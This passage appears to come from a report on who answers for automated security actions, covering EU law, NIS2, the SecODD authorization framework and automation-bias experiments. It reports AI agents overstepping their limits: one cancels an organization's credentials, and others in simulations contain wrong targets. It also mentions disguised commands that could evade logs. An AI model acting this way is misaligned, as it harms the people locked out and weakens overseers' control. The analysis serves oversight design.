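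This is a strong version of the review function, because the reviewer can also stop the system. The enabling function is weaker, because the deployer chooses to use the system but no one in particular has to approve that choice. The parameter function is also weaker, because the overseer may be watching limits that somebody else set. If the head of security can override the overseer's decision to stop the software, the overseer also lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

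A company that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or, if higher, 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The provider or deployer, usually an organization, pays the fine, and the employee who carries out the oversight is accountable to her employer.

### Why security tools may be exempt

Most containment software probably falls outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the definition of a safety component. It lists fire-alarm controls in data centers and water-pressure monitors as examples of safety components.

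The exclusion appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not create a rule of its own. It also covers only products used "solely" for cybersecurity, and a product that blocks attacks and also controls a data center's cooling has a second purpose. Finally, recital 55 concerns only infrastructure. A separate high-risk category includes software that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats might still come under the Act.

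Some automated actions fall outside the Act because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The payroll playbook could therefore count as AI under NIST's definition but not under the EU's.

Classifying a tool by its purpose can overlook the harm it could cause. If security software wrongly isolates the computer that operates a water pump, the pump may stop, just as it might if a pressure monitor failed. The argument for the exclusion is that a test based on possible consequences would cover almost any security product installed at a utility, and the extra cost and delay could leave the utility less protected. A narrower rule could cover only software that can disconnect control equipment without approval.

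The duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the categories described here and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What NIS2 expects of managers

The NIS2 Directive has a wider reach because it applies whether or not software uses AI. It covers medium-sized and large organizations, and some smaller ones, in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Each EU country passes its own laws to carry out the directive, so the details vary.

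Article 20 requires an organization's *management body*, typically its board, to approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Board members must also take training so that they can judge the risks. Article 21 lists the measures, which include incident handling, business continuity, supplier security and procedures for assessing whether the measures work.

Approval resembles the enabling function and oversight resembles review, but both are far removed from any particular action. Article 20 does not specify how much detail the board must see, so a board might approve a 40-page security policy containing one sentence on "automated response". It would be hard to argue that the directors had considered automatic isolation if nobody had told them which machines it could disconnect. A one-page list of action classes, with the worst plausible mistake for each, would give them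 something specific to approve.

Article 20 does not cover thresholds or maximum numbers, and a board would be a poor choice to set them. Directors who meet every other month meet too rarely to adjust a threshold such as a risk score of 90, but they can require that someone be responsible for these limits and ask once a year who that person is.

NIS2 goes further than the AI Act in holding individuals accountable. National law must allow members of the management body to be held liable when the organization breaches Article 21, although special rules may protect public officials. Authorities can also seek a temporary ban on the chief executive of an *essential entity*, the directive's term for the most important organizations, if other enforcement has failed. The organization faces fines too, and national law must set the maximum for an essential entity to at least €10 million or 2 percent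 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The SOC manager is normally not on the board, so Article 20 does not apply to her. If she set a foolish limit, her employer could discipline her, but the regulator would hold the company and its directors responsible. This gives directors a reason to find out who is responsible for each function below them. It could also tempt them to treat the SOC manager's signature as their own protection, which would be unfair to her if they had refused her the staff to do the job.

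### A hospital that isolates workstations

A hypothetical private hospital in the EU has 1,200 employees. Its security software isolates a workstation as soon as it detects a threat with high confidence, with a limit of five workstations an hour. At 2 a.m. the software misclassifies a technician's remote-support tool as an intrusion and disconnects a workstation in intensive care. For the next 40 minutes, the nurses there cannot see new medication orders on it.

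| Text | What it would ask of the hospital | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft profile | If the hospital adopts it: assign responsibility for isolations, identify the leader who approves them, and track errors and overrides | Whomever the hospital names; no penalty |
| Joint guidance on agents | If a language-model agent does the isolating: write down who owns the risk, rate each action by its impact, and require approval for high-impact ones | Whomever the hospital names; no penalty |
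| AI Act | Probably nothing under Articles 14 and 26, since the tool serves only security | The provider and the hospital, if the rules applied |
| NIS2 | The board approves and oversees the security measures, including plans to keep care going | The hospital and, depending on national law, its directors |

The joint guidance would have made the biggest difference that night. Cutting off a workstation in intensive care is surely a high-impact action, so the software would have needed a person's approval first. The hospital would then have needed someone awake at 2 a.m. who could approve a warranted isolation within minutes and contact the ward to ask whether the nurses had another screen.

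The AI Act is more likely to matter if the security function is part of a medical device, such as a scanner's software. Some AI in medical devices is high-risk under separate provisions, which apply from August 2028. Security software that the hospital buys for ordinary workstations is not part of a medical device merely because nurses use those workstations.

NIS2 is the only one of the four that would already bind the hospital. It classifies a health-sector organization of this size as an essential entity. The hospital's duty to plan for business continuity should lead it to keep a second workstation or printed medication orders on the ward, which would have helped whatever the cause of the outage.

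A larger mistake could also trigger NIS2's reporting rules. The directive counts an event that makes an organization's services unavailable as an incident, even if no attacker caused it. If a faulty detection rule isolated 200 workstations and the hospital had to turn patients away, the hospital would probably have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The cap of five isolations an hour makes that much less likely, but none of the four texts specifies who must choose the cap.

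The hospital would have to fill that gap itself. The head of intensive care could decide which of the ward's machines need approval, since she knows what the nurses can manage without. The SOC manager could set the hourly cap, and the board could receive both decisions with the policy it approves. The software would still have to apply those decisions correctly at 2 a.m. *SecODD*, the framework for automated cyber defense, criticizes governance frameworks for not covering that step.

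## A formal test of whether an action was authorized

*SecODD*, an October 2026 paper by Jina Kang, Jeong-Han Yun and Hyesong Choi, describes how an organization could define in advance what its software may do at the moment it acts, and how an investigator could later check whether a particular action was allowed.

The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself, such as motorways in daylight. According to guidance from the University of York, the car must detect when those conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in banking, which should halt, refuse or pass the matter on when a request falls outside the domain in which they were assessed.

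### The four dimensions of the domain

Kang and colleagues define a *Security ODD* by the assets the software may touch, the times at which it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved and the responses it may use. Their example for a company's SOC looks roughly like this:

| Dimension | Authorized | Forbidden | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside production; sandboxed accounts | Production access roles; services that customers use | Forbidden assets need approval from two people |
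| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change-freeze periods | The software only advises if information about changes is missing or stale |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Sensitive data needs explicit authorization in advance |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Cancel every login in the organization; change policies across several customers' systems | A forbidden response forfeits the "safe harbor" described below |

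The domain is a subset of A × T × D × P, the set of all combinations of asset, time, data and permitted response. An action is authorized only if its whole combination is in the subset. For example, isolating a test machine that holds internal data may be authorized on a quiet afternoon but not during a migration.

The payroll clerk's lockout would fall outside this example too, because her work involves sensitive personal data and disabling an account isn't among the authorized responses. Her employer would have to write its own domain, which could allow lockouts of ordinary employees at any time, and of payroll staff at any time except the night before payday. The Security Autonomy Matrix could include the same exception among an action's limits, but it has no separate field for times, so whoever fills in the row has to think of adding it.

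The domain can also change with circumstances, through an extra rule, Φ. For example, a severe sign of ransomware, combined with a fresh attestation (a recent signed statement about a system's condition), may temporarily allow the software to isolate a production machine that is normally off-limits. The formal definition doesn't quite match this example, because it applies Φ only to combinations already inside the domain, so Φ could narrow permissions but not widen them.

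### Control states and tiers

The software is always in one of four control states. Three of these correspond to tiers, which determine what the organization must do before it may use those states.

| Control state | What the software does | Tier and its duties |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, advisory | Proposes an action for a person to approve | T1: ordinary AI governance |
| s₁, reversible automated | Acts, and can undo the action within a set time | T2: risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and update controls |
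| s₂, high-impact automated | Acts on permission given in advance; people must review the action afterwards | T3: the full safe harbor, formal authorization, independent validation, financial responsibility and reports to a registry |
| s₃, halt | Stops, keeping only minimal authority | None |

Alarms, overrides and failed updates can change the software's state. A qualified operator must be able to stop the software through at least two independent channels, so that an attacker who disables the usual console cannot keep it running.

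The rules for high-impact actions conflict. By definition, software in s₂ acts on earlier permission and people review the result. But under the paper's engineering requirements, two people must approve any T3 action that affects identities, customer-facing systems or policies across several customers. The paper's example of an s₂ action is freezing a *service principal* (an account that a program uses) on a critical system, which affects an identity. If two people must approve every freeze, the action isn't automated and belongs in s₀.

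Dual approval could instead mean that two people approve the whole class of actions beforehand. However, Kang and colleagues later treat a mass lockout as a failure of oversight because staff heard about it only afterward, which suggests they want approval for each action. A company that adopts the scheme would have to choose between these readings, since approving each action requires two people to be available at all hours.

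### The chance of an override in time

The *intervention probability* measures whether human oversight would work in practice:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[a qualified person overrides the action within τ_O | s, t]

Here s is the control state, t is the time, and τ_O is the longest acceptable delay. For the payroll lockout, an override means restoring the clerk's account before the bank's deadline, so τ_O must be somewhat less than three hours.

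Kang and colleagues would estimate P_int from logs of when staff acknowledged an action, tests of the override channels and confirmations from on-call staff. They don't explain how to combine these records. The simplest method would be to hold drills. If the SOC manager ran 50 unannounced drills and someone restored the account in time in 40 of them, the estimate would be 0.8. With so few drills, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.67 and 0.89.

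The overall success rate can also differ from the rate at the relevant time of day. Suppose staff succeeded in 29 of 30 drills by day but only 11 of 20 at night. The overall rate is still 0.8, but the night rate of 0.55 is the one that applies to the clerk's lockout.

Whether an overseer is "qualified" is harder to measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what an overseer needs to act: authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination. A log can show that the analyst's login worked and that she clicked "acknowledge" within a minute, but not whether she would have been willing to restore an account that might belong to a thief.

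A drill that begins with an instruction to restore the account would therefore overestimate P_int. A better drill would begin with a phone call from a confused employee, so that the analyst has to work out for herself that the software made a mistake.

### Role, authority, duty and evidence

For each party involved, SecODD keeps a record of its role, what it has authority to do, what it must do, and what evidence it must be able to produce. The paper fills in three examples, which this table shortens:

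| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organization, including the SOC supervisor | Demand a handover, halt the software, suspend a tier | Write the domain, approve high-impact actions, rehearse override and rollback | Versions of the domain, acknowledgement logs, drill records |
| Security vendor | Send urgent updates, report drift, retire playbooks | Validate the conditions for safe use, disclose known limits | Model and policy versions, test reports |
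| Managed provider | Hold actions that await approval, trigger a report to the registry | Monitor, preserve data, cooperate with investigators | Escalation logs, service reports |

A name in an authorization table shows an investigator whom to question. The evidence column in this record is useful because it also shows which documents that person should have ready. If the SOC supervisor is required to rehearse overrides but has no drill records, the investigator doesn't need to decide whether her account of the drills is believable.

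The deploying organization's row is too broad, though, because at the invented company it covers the holders of all three functions. If nobody had written the payday exception, the record would correctly point to the company but wouldn't show whose job it was to write it. The row should be split by function, with a name for each.

### A safe harbor without immunity

In law, a safe harbor usually protects people from liability if they have met certain conditions. Kang and colleagues use the term for something weaker. Their *Mitigation Safe Harbor* is a file of evidence that an organization took due care, and they state that it grants no automatic legal immunity. An organization qualifies only if it meets all seven conditions:

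1. It has declared a domain and a list of forbidden actions, and keeps track of their versions.
2. It has authorized high-impact actions in advance and arranged for people to review them within τ_O.
3. Independent evaluators have attacked the system and run it in *shadow mode*, in which it records what it would do without doing it.
4. The logs are tamper-evident.
5. It applies safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
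6. It regularly rehearses rollback and overrides through several channels.
7. It reports incidents to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

British traffic law provides an example of immunity. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a part of the Automated Vehicles Act, a person in position to control an authorized self-driving vehicle is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals that she must take over and the time allowed for this runs out. No comparable rule would protect a SOC supervisor who met all seven of SecODD's conditions, although she would have good documents to show a court.

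Kang and colleagues cite an older British law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, as an inspiration. Its section 4 lets an insurer exclude or limit cover for an accident caused by a missing safety-critical update, if the insured person knew or ought to have known that the update was safety-critical. Condition 5 is stricter because it depends only on the vendor's deadline. A customer who prudently delays updates to avoid a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage would lose the safe harbor if the delay ran past that deadline.

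### Logs and rehearsals as evidence

The person accountable for an action can explain it only if there is a reliable record of it. SecODD requires the log to include the alerts and other information the software received, its confidence scores, the actions it considered, the commands it ran and any override. The log must also include the exact model, instructions and playbook in use, so an investigator can tell whether a recent update changed the software's behavior.

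The software must not be able to rewrite this log. One safeguard is a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. For high-impact systems, the paper also recommends a one-way channel to the log. The disguised commands in OpenAI's test are a good reason to use one, although it can't preserve information that never reaches it.

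The paper measures *evidence completeness*, the share of required items that are available after an incident, and sets a default minimum of 95 percent. If the log needs 20 items, one can be missing, even if it is the command that locked out the clerk. A company should always require a few of these items and apply the percentage to the rest.

Keeping only the alert would be a poor substitute. Canale (2026) found in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* that, in a simulated network, the alerts that detected an attack contained on average 25 to 74 percent of its events, depending on the detection method. An investigator with only the alert might never learn that the clerk was travelling.

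The record should also include people's actions. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls for documenting each intervention and its effects, so that people can later judge whether it was appropriate and adjust the system. At the invented company, that would mean logging every account the help desk restores and the reason for restoring it.

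Rollback rehearsals provide evidence that the company could have repaired a mistake. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, SecODD suspends T2 or T3 authority until a new test succeeds. This is one of the paper's best rules, because a bad result removes the authority without anyone having to admit that granting it was a mistake.

The rehearsal needs to match the largest action the domain allows. An administrator who can restore one account in a minute will pass a test with one account, but would need more than 33 hours to restore the accounts of all 2,000 employees one by one.

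### Working the formula

SecODD combines the domain, the intervention probability and the safe harbor in a single number:

L = α·[outside the domain] + β·(1 − P_int) + γ·[safe harbor violated]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The weights α, β and γ are for policymakers or the organization to set. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a P_int of 0.8, the results are:

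| Action | Calculation | L |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain, safe harbor intact | 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0 | 0.06 |
| Outside the domain, safe harbor intact | 0.4 + 0.06 + 0 | 0.46 |
| Outside the domain, safe harbor violated | 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.3 | 0.76 |

A higher L means that the deploying organization is more accountable for that action. Kang and colleagues intend L to direct an investigator to the domain, the override logs and the safe-harbor file. They say that it is not a formula for damages, and a score of 46 percent doesn't mean that the company is 46 percent to blame or owes 46 percent of the damage.

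L also doesn't depend on whether the action was right or how much harm it did. A wrong lockout inside the domain scores 0.06, though the head of security still owes the clerk an explanation. Even 2,000 wrong lockouts would score 0.06 if the domain allowed them. An isolation that stopped a real attack scores 0.46 if the machine was off-limits.

The choice of weights can change which of two actions scores worse. Suppose one action is outside the domain but staff could almost certainly have stopped it (P_int = 0.9), while another is inside the domain but staff had little chance of stopping it (P_int = 0.2). The safe harbor is intact for both. With the weights above, the scores are 0.43 and 0.24. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, they are 0.26 and 0.48. An organization should fix its weights before an incident, because choosing them afterward would let it decide which action looked worse.

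The three terms also overlap. The paper's test of human oversight requires 95 percent of overrides to happen within τ_O. A company with a P_int of 0.8 would probably fail it, and if that failure also violated the safe harbor, L for the authorized action would rise from 0.06 to 0.36. The safe harbor is also all-or-nothing, so a company that files its 30-day report late could have the same 0.3 added to L as one that kept no logs.

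Another problem is that a company can lower L by declaring a wider domain. If it authorizes every response on every machine at all hours, the first term is always zero. Independent evaluation gives some protection, because a wider domain requires more testing. But someone outside the SOC should also ask why the domain is so wide.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

In the first of the paper's two scenarios, staff are carrying out an approved bulk migration that renames large numbers of files on a critical application server. A T2 agent sees a program renaming the files, which is typical of ransomware, so it isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes a service principal. The isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

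Kang and colleagues judge the action to be outside the declared domain because that domain did not include the migration period. They find that the logs, the override and the rollback all pass. They attribute most of the failure to the deploying organization, which had not passed the migration schedule to the security software. The supplier is accountable for a detector that was too sensitive to changes in its data, and the infrastructure provider for the quality of log delivery. If P_int were 0.95, L would be about 0.42 with the invented weights, nearly all of it from the domain term.

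The scenario is in the wrong tier by the paper's definitions. The paper's example of a high-impact action is freezing a service principal on a critical system, so a playbook that includes this step should be in T3. T3 requires two people to approve the freeze, and the scenario mentions no such approval, so the oversight check should fail. Assigning each playbook to the tier of its most serious step would prevent this mistake.

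The Φ rule is also a problem because the paper's example allows isolation of a production machine when there are severe signs of ransomware, and mass renaming looks like one. If the attestation had been fresh, the mistaken isolation could have counted as authorized, and L would have fallen to about 0.02. An exception for emergencies should therefore not depend solely on an alarm that might be false.

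To prevent a repeat, Kang and colleagues would limit the software to giving advice when information about changes is missing, and would require two independent signs of ransomware. The second measure works only if the two signs don't fail together. Ghanem gives a formula for flaws that get past both a builder and a checker, in which the joint failure rate is the product of the separate rates plus their covariance, which measures how far they fail on the same cases. The same formula applies to false alarms. If renaming and heavy disk use each cause a false alarm on 1 percent of days, and the alarms are unrelated, both occur on one day in 10,000. But if migrations cause all the false alarms and always set off both signs, both occur on one day in 100 and the second sign adds no protection.

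### A mass lockout

The second scenario involves the one-time codes people type to log in. A phone and a server each compute the code from a shared secret and the current time, so legitimate users' codes fail if the two clocks don't match. After maintenance throws one clock off, an agent sees a burst of failed codes and mistakes it for *credential stuffing*, in which attackers try stolen passwords in bulk. Someone has given the agent too much authority, and it cancels the entire organization's credentials.

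The agent was in s₂, and maintenance with clock drift was outside the domain. Human oversight also failed, because the case reached a person only after the lockout. The paper identifies four gaps without assigning each to a role, but its lists of duties suggest who should answer for them:

| Gap | Likely role | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No signal that maintenance was in progress | Deploying organization | Versions of the domain |
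| No test of clock drift | Vendor | Evaluation reports |
| Late escalation | SOC supervisor, or the managed provider if it was on watch | Escalation and acknowledgement logs |
| No cap on the number of accounts | Deploying organization | Limits in the domain |

With the invented weights, L would be at least 0.7 if no one could override the action in time. The paper mentions only the domain and override terms, but its example table treats an organization-wide revocation as a breach of the safe harbor, which would raise L to 1.

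Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's T3 authority and remove organization-wide revocation from its default permissions. Any high-impact action on identities would need approval from the SOC supervisor and the person in charge of accounts and logins. During maintenance, the agent could still slow login attempts or ask for extra proof of identity. These measures would hinder a real attacker and leave most employees able to work.

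The evidence may be harder to collect than the table suggests. In the April 2025 lockout that Office 365 for IT Pros describes, the customer's log showed the change but not Microsoft's reason for it. SecODD cannot compel a vendor to hand over its records, so a customer would need a contract that requires the vendor to do so.

### Evidence from outside the model

Both scenarios are thought experiments in which Kang and colleagues applied their rules to assumed facts. They say that the passes and failures are not measurements from a working SOC. Studies without real SOC data are common in the field. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found that only 9 of 87 core studies used real SOC alerts or systems in operation.

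Canale's simulation gives some support for setting limits before software acts. A language model that screened alerts removed 90 percent of the false positives it saw, but also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Canale then added a fixed policy that determined which alerts the model could close. Under this policy, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated environments, but dismissed four in three new ones. The simulation tested closing alerts, so the result may not apply to isolating machines.

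Other simulations show why authorization isn't enough. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four AI models, all since superseded, 40 simulated incidents each. The models could isolate machines, block domains and reset users. Each model identified the real threat when it acted, but also contained at least one wrong target in 45 to 82.5 percent of incidents. Only 38 to 54 percent of containment actions came after the model had looked up trusted evidence about the target. If a company's domain had allowed those actions, SecODD's domain check would have passed all of them, including the wrong ones. The company could also require the software to check such evidence before it contains anything.

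Kang and colleagues want to calibrate the weights with data from shadow mode, override drills and real incidents. Those data could produce a good estimate of P_int, but they could not show that leaving the domain should have a weight of 0.4, because there is no independent measure of accountability to check that weight against.

Researchers could run a more practical test without the number. They could give the same incident files to two groups of investigators, only one of which used SecODD, and compare how often the investigators in each group agreed on which role had failed.

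## Experiments on people who answer for automation

Authorization tables, trading rules and SecODD's safe harbor are all based on the assumption that people supervise software better when they have to answer for it. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, mostly on students and pilots in simulators, with mixed results. Other researchers have measured how much of an outcome the supervisor determines and whom people blame when the outcome is bad.

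### Missing problems and following bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, distinguishes two errors that this bias produces. A person makes an *omission error* when she misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. She makes a *commission error* when she follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An analyst who approves the payroll clerk's lockout without looking at the travel calendar risks a commission error.

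Skitka had 80 students fly a simplified simulator for a little over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported their position at points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew the aid could be wrong and the other instruments were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them.

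The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. Warning analysts that their software makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them check it. The aid was still worth having, since the students who used it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

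### When accountability helps

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still cites this result and contrasts it with training, which does not reliably help. In a healthcare study that RAND describes, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than novices or experts did.

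*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a more recent experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

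Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits and found no significant effect on their performance. A later analysis of the data found less bias among pilots who already felt accountable for their flying and their use of the automation. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also linked feeling accountable to lower bias. This link is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

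One possible explanation for the pilots' result is that professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's request adds little. If so, formally naming an experienced analyst as accountable might change her behavior less than naming a new one.

Just telling people that they are responsible may not work either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, describes responsibility, unlike accountability, as mostly a duty to complete a task. This may explain why the result differs from those of the earlier experiments, since a user told "this is your decision" has that duty but may not expect anyone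 to ask for her reasons.

Lerner (2003) reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make judgment worse, depending on the conditions. For a SOC, the most useful condition to get right is probably what people answer for. An analyst whose manager asks only about the length of the queue has a reason to approve faster, but having to justify a few of her approvals every week would give her a reason to check them.

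### Measuring a person's share in an outcome

A supervisor can be careful and still have almost no influence on what happens. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure this influence, which they call *causal responsibility*. They distinguish it from *role responsibility*, the duties for which a person is accountable to others.

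The measure uses *entropy*, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For software that recommends an action to a person, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the software's recommendation and Z is the action that follows. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they do, which the person accounts for.

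Suppose the software recommends locking half of a set of suspicious accounts and leaving the other half open. The analyst follows 90 percent of both kinds of recommendation. Half of the accounts end up locked, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits, so her share is 0.47. If she follows 99 percent of the recommendations, her share falls to 0.08, and if she follows all of them, it falls to zero.

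An approval rate alone does not determine the share. Suppose instead that the software examines 1,000 sign-ins and proposes 100 lockouts. The analyst approves 90 of them and locks no other accounts. She has again approved 90 percent, but her share is only about 0.11, because she also followed the software on the other 900 sign-ins.

A large share does not indicate good supervision, because an analyst who ignored the software and tossed a coin for each account would have a share of 1. The measure also takes the software's settings as given. If the SOC manager raises the threshold for a lockout from 90 to 95, she changes which accounts the software locks, but the formula attributes the effect to the software. When lockouts run automatically within limits (L3), the analyst on duty has a share of zero, and the calculation leaves out the people who allowed the lockouts and set the limits.

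Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system whose operator makes the final decision on every target. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, by their measure of sensitivity, her share drops below 20 percent. Her share is the same whether she must approve each attack or may only veto it, provided that timing doesn't matter. Timing does matter in a SOC, because a lockout that needs approval waits in the analyst's queue.

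The basic formula gives an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine who caused one particular lockout. For a single past event, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures of how much the person contributed to the information behind the decision and how reasonable her action was. An investigator would find the second especially useful, since an analyst can reasonably approve a lockout that turns out to be wrong.

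### Measured and perceived responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items. The items appeared on screen as rectangles, and the defective ones tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification of each item. The experimenters varied how well the students could tell the rectangles apart and how often the light was right. A person or system working alone would classify about 69 percent of items correctly at the low level of ability and about 87 percent at the high level.

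| Student's ability | System's ability | Student's predicted share | Student's measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions assume that people use the system as well as possible. They were fairly close except when a poor inspector worked with a good system. Those students overruled the light far too often and would have done better by always obeying it. A second experiment with 30 students produced almost the same result. The measured share was 43 percent, while the model again predicted 12 percent.

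These students trusted automation too little, whereas Skitka's trusted it too much. The difference may come from how much effort checking took. The inspectors had one task, and the rectangle was right in front of them. Skitka's students had to take their attention off a moving target to read a gauge. An analyst with a long queue is more like Skitka's students, because she has to open other systems to check a proposal and more proposals arrive while she checks.

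Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had contributed. Average ratings followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94, although this compares just six averages. The students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If a SOC manager asks an analyst whether she checks the software's proposals, her answer may therefore mostly reflect her opinion of the software.

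### What this implies for approval requests

*Approval fatigue* means that people examine requests less carefully as the requests pile up. Neither set of experiments measures it directly. Douer and Meyer limited each block to 50 decisions to avoid tiring their participants, while the analyst at the invented company faces hundreds of proposals a day.

The experiments suggest that people can approve wrong actions well before fatigue sets in. If 20 of the company's 400 daily proposals were wrong and analysts followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, they would approve 13 of the 20. The number could be lower if training helps the analysts, or higher if they are tired.

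A company can measure whether its analysts check the software's proposals, but the approval rate is a poor guide. If an analyst approves 98 percent of proposals, the software may be excellent or she may have stopped checking. The time she spends is more informative. If a lockout takes five minutes to check and she approves it in four seconds, she didn't check it. The best test is to insert some proposals that are known to be wrong, with safeguards so they can't take effect, and count how many she approves.

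Approval adds most when the analyst has information that the software lacks. If both have only the failed passwords and the foreign address, she can add little to an accurate system and may make the decisions worse. If she can also check the payroll calendar or telephone the clerk, she can catch errors that the software could never detect. The approval screen should therefore show her the separate pieces of evidence as well as the risk score, which also helped in the hiring experiment.

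Advice from software can improve people's accuracy even when they rely on it too much. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent with AI, although automation bias accounted for almost half of their remaining mistakes.

These results do not rule out per-action approval for a few high-impact actions. They are consistent with Ghanem's hypothesis about auditing samples for common, reversible lockouts, but they do not test it.

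### From the laboratory to the SOC

Both kinds of laboratory task share a basic feature with work in a SOC, in that a person combines an automated warning with her own evidence. But they leave out much of what makes a SOC difficult.

The inspectors found out within seconds whether each decision was right, so they could learn how far to trust the light. Analysts in a SOC often get no such feedback. Defects were also common, at 40 percent of items, while real intrusions may be rare among thousands of harmless sign-ins, which would give analysts less opportunity to learn what an attack looks like.

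Skitka's students could rely on gauges that were always correct, but a SOC's logs may be incomplete or altered by an intruder, so careful checking would prevent fewer errors in a SOC than it could have in the simulator. In the inspection task, the person and the system made errors independently, whereas an analyst often reads the same logs as the software and can be misled by the same entry.

The accountability also differs, because participants in an experiment answer to a researcher for an afternoon, while an analyst answers to her manager for years and could lose her job over a serious mistake. That could make her more careful, or it could lead her to lock every doubtful account so that nobody can accuse her of missing a thief. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that surprisingly little research covers accountability in work with automation. The pilots were the participants most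 like experienced analysts, so their result is a good reason not to expect too much from naming someone as accountable.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person leaves the system and the organization behind it comparatively undamaged.

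*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a likely example at an Israeli cheese factory. The factory's control room runs day and night in 12-hour shifts, so it resembles a SOC more than a student laboratory does. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk tanks is empty, the operator presses a button to wash the tank. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty, and washing that tank ruins the milk.

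The researchers calculated that the operator should always obey the alerts, since almost all of them are true. Even if he suspects an alert is false, the tank is 99.8 percent likely to be empty. Inspecting it would cost an expected 748 shekels in lost production, compared with 11 shekels for the risk of washing a full tank. An operator who follows this policy has a causal share of zero.

The researchers then described a case to five people at the factory. During a busy shift, an operator obeys a false alert and ruins 2,000 liters of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held him fully responsible. In another version, the operator doubts an alert, climbs up to look and finds the tank empty, which delays production by 15 minutes. Three of the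 five still considered him responsible for the loss.

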